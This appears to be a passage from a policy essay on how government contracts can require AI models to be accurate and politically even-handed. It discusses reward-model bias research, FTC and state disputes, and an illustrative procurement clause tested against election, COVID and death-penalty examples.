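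A summary can be checked against its source, which makes its emphasis easier to judge than most. If 3,000 comments oppose a rule and a model summarizes opinion as evenly divided, the summary is wrong. But the number of comments on each side is a poor guide to how much space each side deserves, because thousands may be copies of one form letter, while a single hospital's comment may contain the only evidence about cost.

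Hickok questioned whether language models can meet an accuracy duty at all, arguing that they repeat patterns in their training text and have no mechanism for establishing facts. That argument goes too far for a model that can look up the official count of electoral votes and quote it. The developer still has to decide which sources such a model should rely on, so a contract that names them helps both the developer and the official.

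### Does training for truth change a model's politics?

Training may not separate accuracy from stance, even if a contract does. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues ran an early experiment on this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They used reward models, which developers use in post-training to score a language model's answers. They trained models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements. One collection contained questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, and the others covered facts from Wikipedia, science and everyday knowledge. The researchers removed the small amount of political content they found.

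They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection. This lean was usually stronger in larger models and was especially strong on labour unions, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

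Wording was one possible explanation for the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that learns only from short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, but its results had no clear relationship to the original ones for the other three collections, and the researchers left the cause open.

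The experiment is most useful as a warning that a developer who trains a model more heavily on facts might shift its politics without meaning to. It does not establish that the truth leans left. A list of scientific facts cannot settle which side is right about the death penalty, yet training on such lists changed how the reward models scored the two sides. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, wrote the political statements and may have made one side's sound more factual. The reward models were also small by today's standards, and they score text rather than answer users.

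Developers can also train directly for even-handedness, as Phan and colleagues did, instead of hoping it will follow from accuracy. But a model can take balance too far, as Fisher and colleagues found when they asked about basic human rights. Sakhawat and colleagues tested models that classified neutral text as left-leaning, and a grader with the same bias could mark a plain factual answer as slanted.

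The duties to keep a model accurate and ideologically neutral may or may not conflict, so after a vendor retrains a model to fix one fault, the agency should repeat its tests for both accuracy and slant.

### When the buyer is part of the argument

Someone also has to decide what is accurate. In a federal contract, that person is an official whose government may have taken a side.

A member of the public might ask a health agency's chatbot where COVID-19 came from. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government COVID website with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. The CIA had favoured that explanation in January, with low confidence, while other intelligence agencies had leaned towards a natural origin. A chatbot that described this disagreement would acknowledge uncertainty, as GSA's clause requires, but would also contradict the White House page. Officials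 could have made the opposite mistake, treating a natural origin as settled, in early 2021, when Facebook was removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made.

Federal and state governments are arguing about what accuracy means for AI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requested comment on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the proposal's main argument, that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at "truthful and accurate outputs", so a company that steers its system towards unexpected goals without an adequate disclaimer is likely to deceive them. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI law as an example of a state apparently coercing companies into altering outputs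 to suit the state's ideology.

A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers value accuracy but replied that models are not inherently unbiased, so removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". If a developer adjusted a hiring tool that ranked women below equally qualified men, the states would say the change made the tool more accurate. A federal official could say it made the tool less accurate by distorting what it had learned from the data.

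*EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objected that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the FTC was right to raise free speech concerns about the state laws but urged it to be restrained about its own authority.

Their objections are strongest against a rule for the whole market. An agency can't buy a model sensibly without judging whether its answers are wrong. But it can commit to particular sources before a dispute begins and let someone else decide whether an answer contradicts them.

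### Four ways to handle stance

Named sources help with accuracy but don't resolve most questions of stance. An agency could address those questions through disclosure, its own system prompt, a test with mirrored requests, or duties written for a particular job.

Disclosure requirements have held up best in court, though not always. California requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued, arguing that the state was indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of Judge Jesus Bernal's decision not to block the law. He found nothing in the law's text to suggest an attempt to steer outputs. A customer might want the summary simply to learn whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

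But Bernal used a stricter test than *Zauderer*'s and warned that xAI might still win after a fuller hearing. xAI appealed, and in July MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported that the state was defending the law as a rule about commercial speech.

The main difference from *X Corp.* is that a developer can list its data sources without saying what it thinks of them. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, and they think a duty to name sources is easier to defend than a duty to assess possible bias. A federal buyer has more freedom than California, but the advice is still good. An agency would get more useful documents by asking for the system prompt, the full results of a named test and the training summary that California already requires than by asking for "known political biases", as GSA did in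 March. Hickok noted that OMB's memo does not ask for data sources. Disclosure does not change the model's answers unless someone acts on the information.

An agency has more control if it writes the system prompt itself. It could tell a benefits chatbot to explain the rules and decline to say whether they are fair. It would then be clear who chose the stance, although a prompt can't reliably remove a political lean the model acquired in post-training. If the prompt were secret, officials could also slant answers while users blamed the developer. In the pregnancy clinic case, the justices quoted a history of governments manipulating what doctors told patients. In the 1930s, for example, Soviet officials ordered doctors to refuse workers medical leave and to hide the order from them. Agencies should publish the prompts they write for public chatbots.

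A minimum score on mirrored requests works well for refusals and for help with writing, where the model should treat both sides alike, but it works badly for facts. A model that argues equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would earn a high score even though one of the two arguments is false. An agency therefore has to leave out pairs in which one side depends on a false claim, and officials could abuse that exception by declaring the other party's arguments false.

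The narrowest option is to set requirements for a single task. For example, an agency could require a tool that summarises public comments to report every argument made in more than a set number of distinct comments. An official could check this in an afternoon, and the rule would not address the model's politics in general. But someone would have to write a separate rule for every use, and that would be hard for a research assistant that staff can ask about anything.

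These options work best together. The agency can collect documents before buying, publish its own instructions, use mirrored requests where both sides are legitimate, and limit all three to the work it is paying for.

### A sample clause

No agency has adopted the following wording, which is only an illustration.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. *Scope.* These duties cover only the copy of the model supplied under this contract and only the uses in Schedule A.
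>
> 2. *Accuracy.* The vendor shall use reasonable efforts to prevent the model from stating as fact anything the sources in Schedule B show to be false. Where those sources disagree or report uncertainty, the model shall not claim certainty. An agency that alleges an error must identify the statement and the source that contradicts it.
>
> 3. *Even-handedness.* The vendor shall use reasonable efforts to ensure that the model (a) gives comparable help with mirrored requests on the subjects in Schedule C; (b) includes each side's main arguments when it describes a dispute about values or policy; and (c) does not recommend a side in such a dispute unless the user or the agency asks it to. Nothing in this paragraph requires the model to make a false statement.
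>
> 4. *Agency instructions.* The agency shall publish any system prompt it writes. The vendor is not responsible for any slant the prompt causes.
>
> 5. *Breach.* A single answer is not a breach. The agency may allege a breach only if failures are repeated, reviewers outside the purchasing office have confirmed them, and the vendor has had 30 days to correct them.

The agency would publish all three schedules with the solicitation and could change them later only with the vendor's agreement. Schedule B would list dated records and research reviews, and exclude press releases and anything else that political appointees had written. Schedule C would also contain the grading instructions and the pass mark.

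The burden of proof in paragraph 2 comes from *Milkovich*. Paragraphs 2 and 3 are separate, much as Ofcom separates accuracy from impartiality, so an official can't use a word like "objectivity" to turn a complaint about tone into a complaint about truth. The phrase "reasonable efforts" comes from GSA's clause.

### Two prompts under the clause

Suppose Schedule B lists the National Archives' record of electoral votes, and the model answers the question about the 2020 election by saying that Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 306 votes to 232. Trump still says he won, so a political appointee might want the model to call the result uncertain. The appointee could not use paragraph 2 to require that, because the answer contains no false statement and the record shows no uncertainty about the count. Paragraph 3(b) doesn't apply either, because who won an election is not a question of values or policy.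 The model could accurately add that Trump disputes the result.

One user might instead request a speech claiming that Trump won the 2020 election, and another a speech claiming that Biden won. Paragraph 3 allows the model to treat these parallel requests differently because it can meet only the second without making a false statement. The model would still have to help equally with speeches for and against stricter voting rules.

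The death penalty question is much harder. Suppose the model answers that the country should abolish capital punishment because this would promote fairness. No source could prove that false, so paragraph 2 does not apply. But the model has recommended a side without being asked, and if it does this repeatedly, the agency can use paragraph 3(c). The vendor might be able to fix this by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

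Now suppose the model's output contains no recommendation but includes the claim that executions deter murder. In 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on murder rates. If Schedule B lists that report, the claim is more certain than the source supports. The claim that executions do not deter murder would have the same fault. Paragraph 2 applies equally to both claims because it concerns the evidence for a claim, not the policy that the claim supports.

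The clause is weakest when every sentence in an answer is true. Asked whether the country should abolish the death penalty, the model might give five paragraphs on wrongful convictions, cost and racial disparities, and then half a sentence on justice for victims' families. This answer arguably complies with paragraph 3(b), because it includes a main argument for each side. Reviewers could also ask whether the country should keep the death penalty, and vary the wording. If the case for abolition always gets more space, they have good evidence of a lean. But abolitionists may have more separate arguments, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether they do, as the judges did about the wrestling column.

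Because of this uncertainty, an agency should usually require no more than a correction when reviewers think an answer is slanted even though every statement in it is true.

### Could either party misuse it?

Kagan's mirror test can be applied to the people enforcing a clause as well as to its wording. A Republican official who disliked the answer about 2020 could not successfully challenge it under paragraph 2. The same is true of a Democratic official who disliked being told that, as the Senate Intelligence Committee found, there is no evidence that Russian hackers changed votes in 2016.

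Both officials would do better to act before the purchase, when the agency chooses the sources. A Republican administration could list a think tank's paper as the authority on climate policy, and a Democratic one could list an advocacy group's review of gun control. The vendor would then have to treat one side's conclusions as fact, so the accuracy duty would impose a stance. Excluding political appointees' work helps keep out the White House's COVID page, but an agency can't exclude every government source without losing the official statistics it needs. Even those statistics are open to political pressure. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Specifying dated editions would at least prevent officials from rewriting a source during the contract, and publishing the list would let vendors and journalists object before anyone signed.

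Officials could also choose test topics that suit their party. An agency could reduce this risk by having reviewers from each party nominate the same number of topics, and by giving every vendor the same test.

GSA's wording does worse than the sample clause because an official of either party could call the answers about COVID-19 or the death penalty "unsolicited ideological content" without identifying a false sentence or an unequal pair. McSherry told Will that the government should set requirements that contractors and "the relatively educated public" can understand. The sample clause comes closer to meeting that standard, although people would certainly dispute what counts as "main arguments".

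A duty of accuracy or even-handedness, however it is worded, cannot stop officials from suspending a model or ending a contract without alleging a breach. A vendor that lost its contract this way after its model gave an unwelcome answer would have to prove retaliation. The sample clause would protect the vendor only from an official who tried to treat the answer as a breach.
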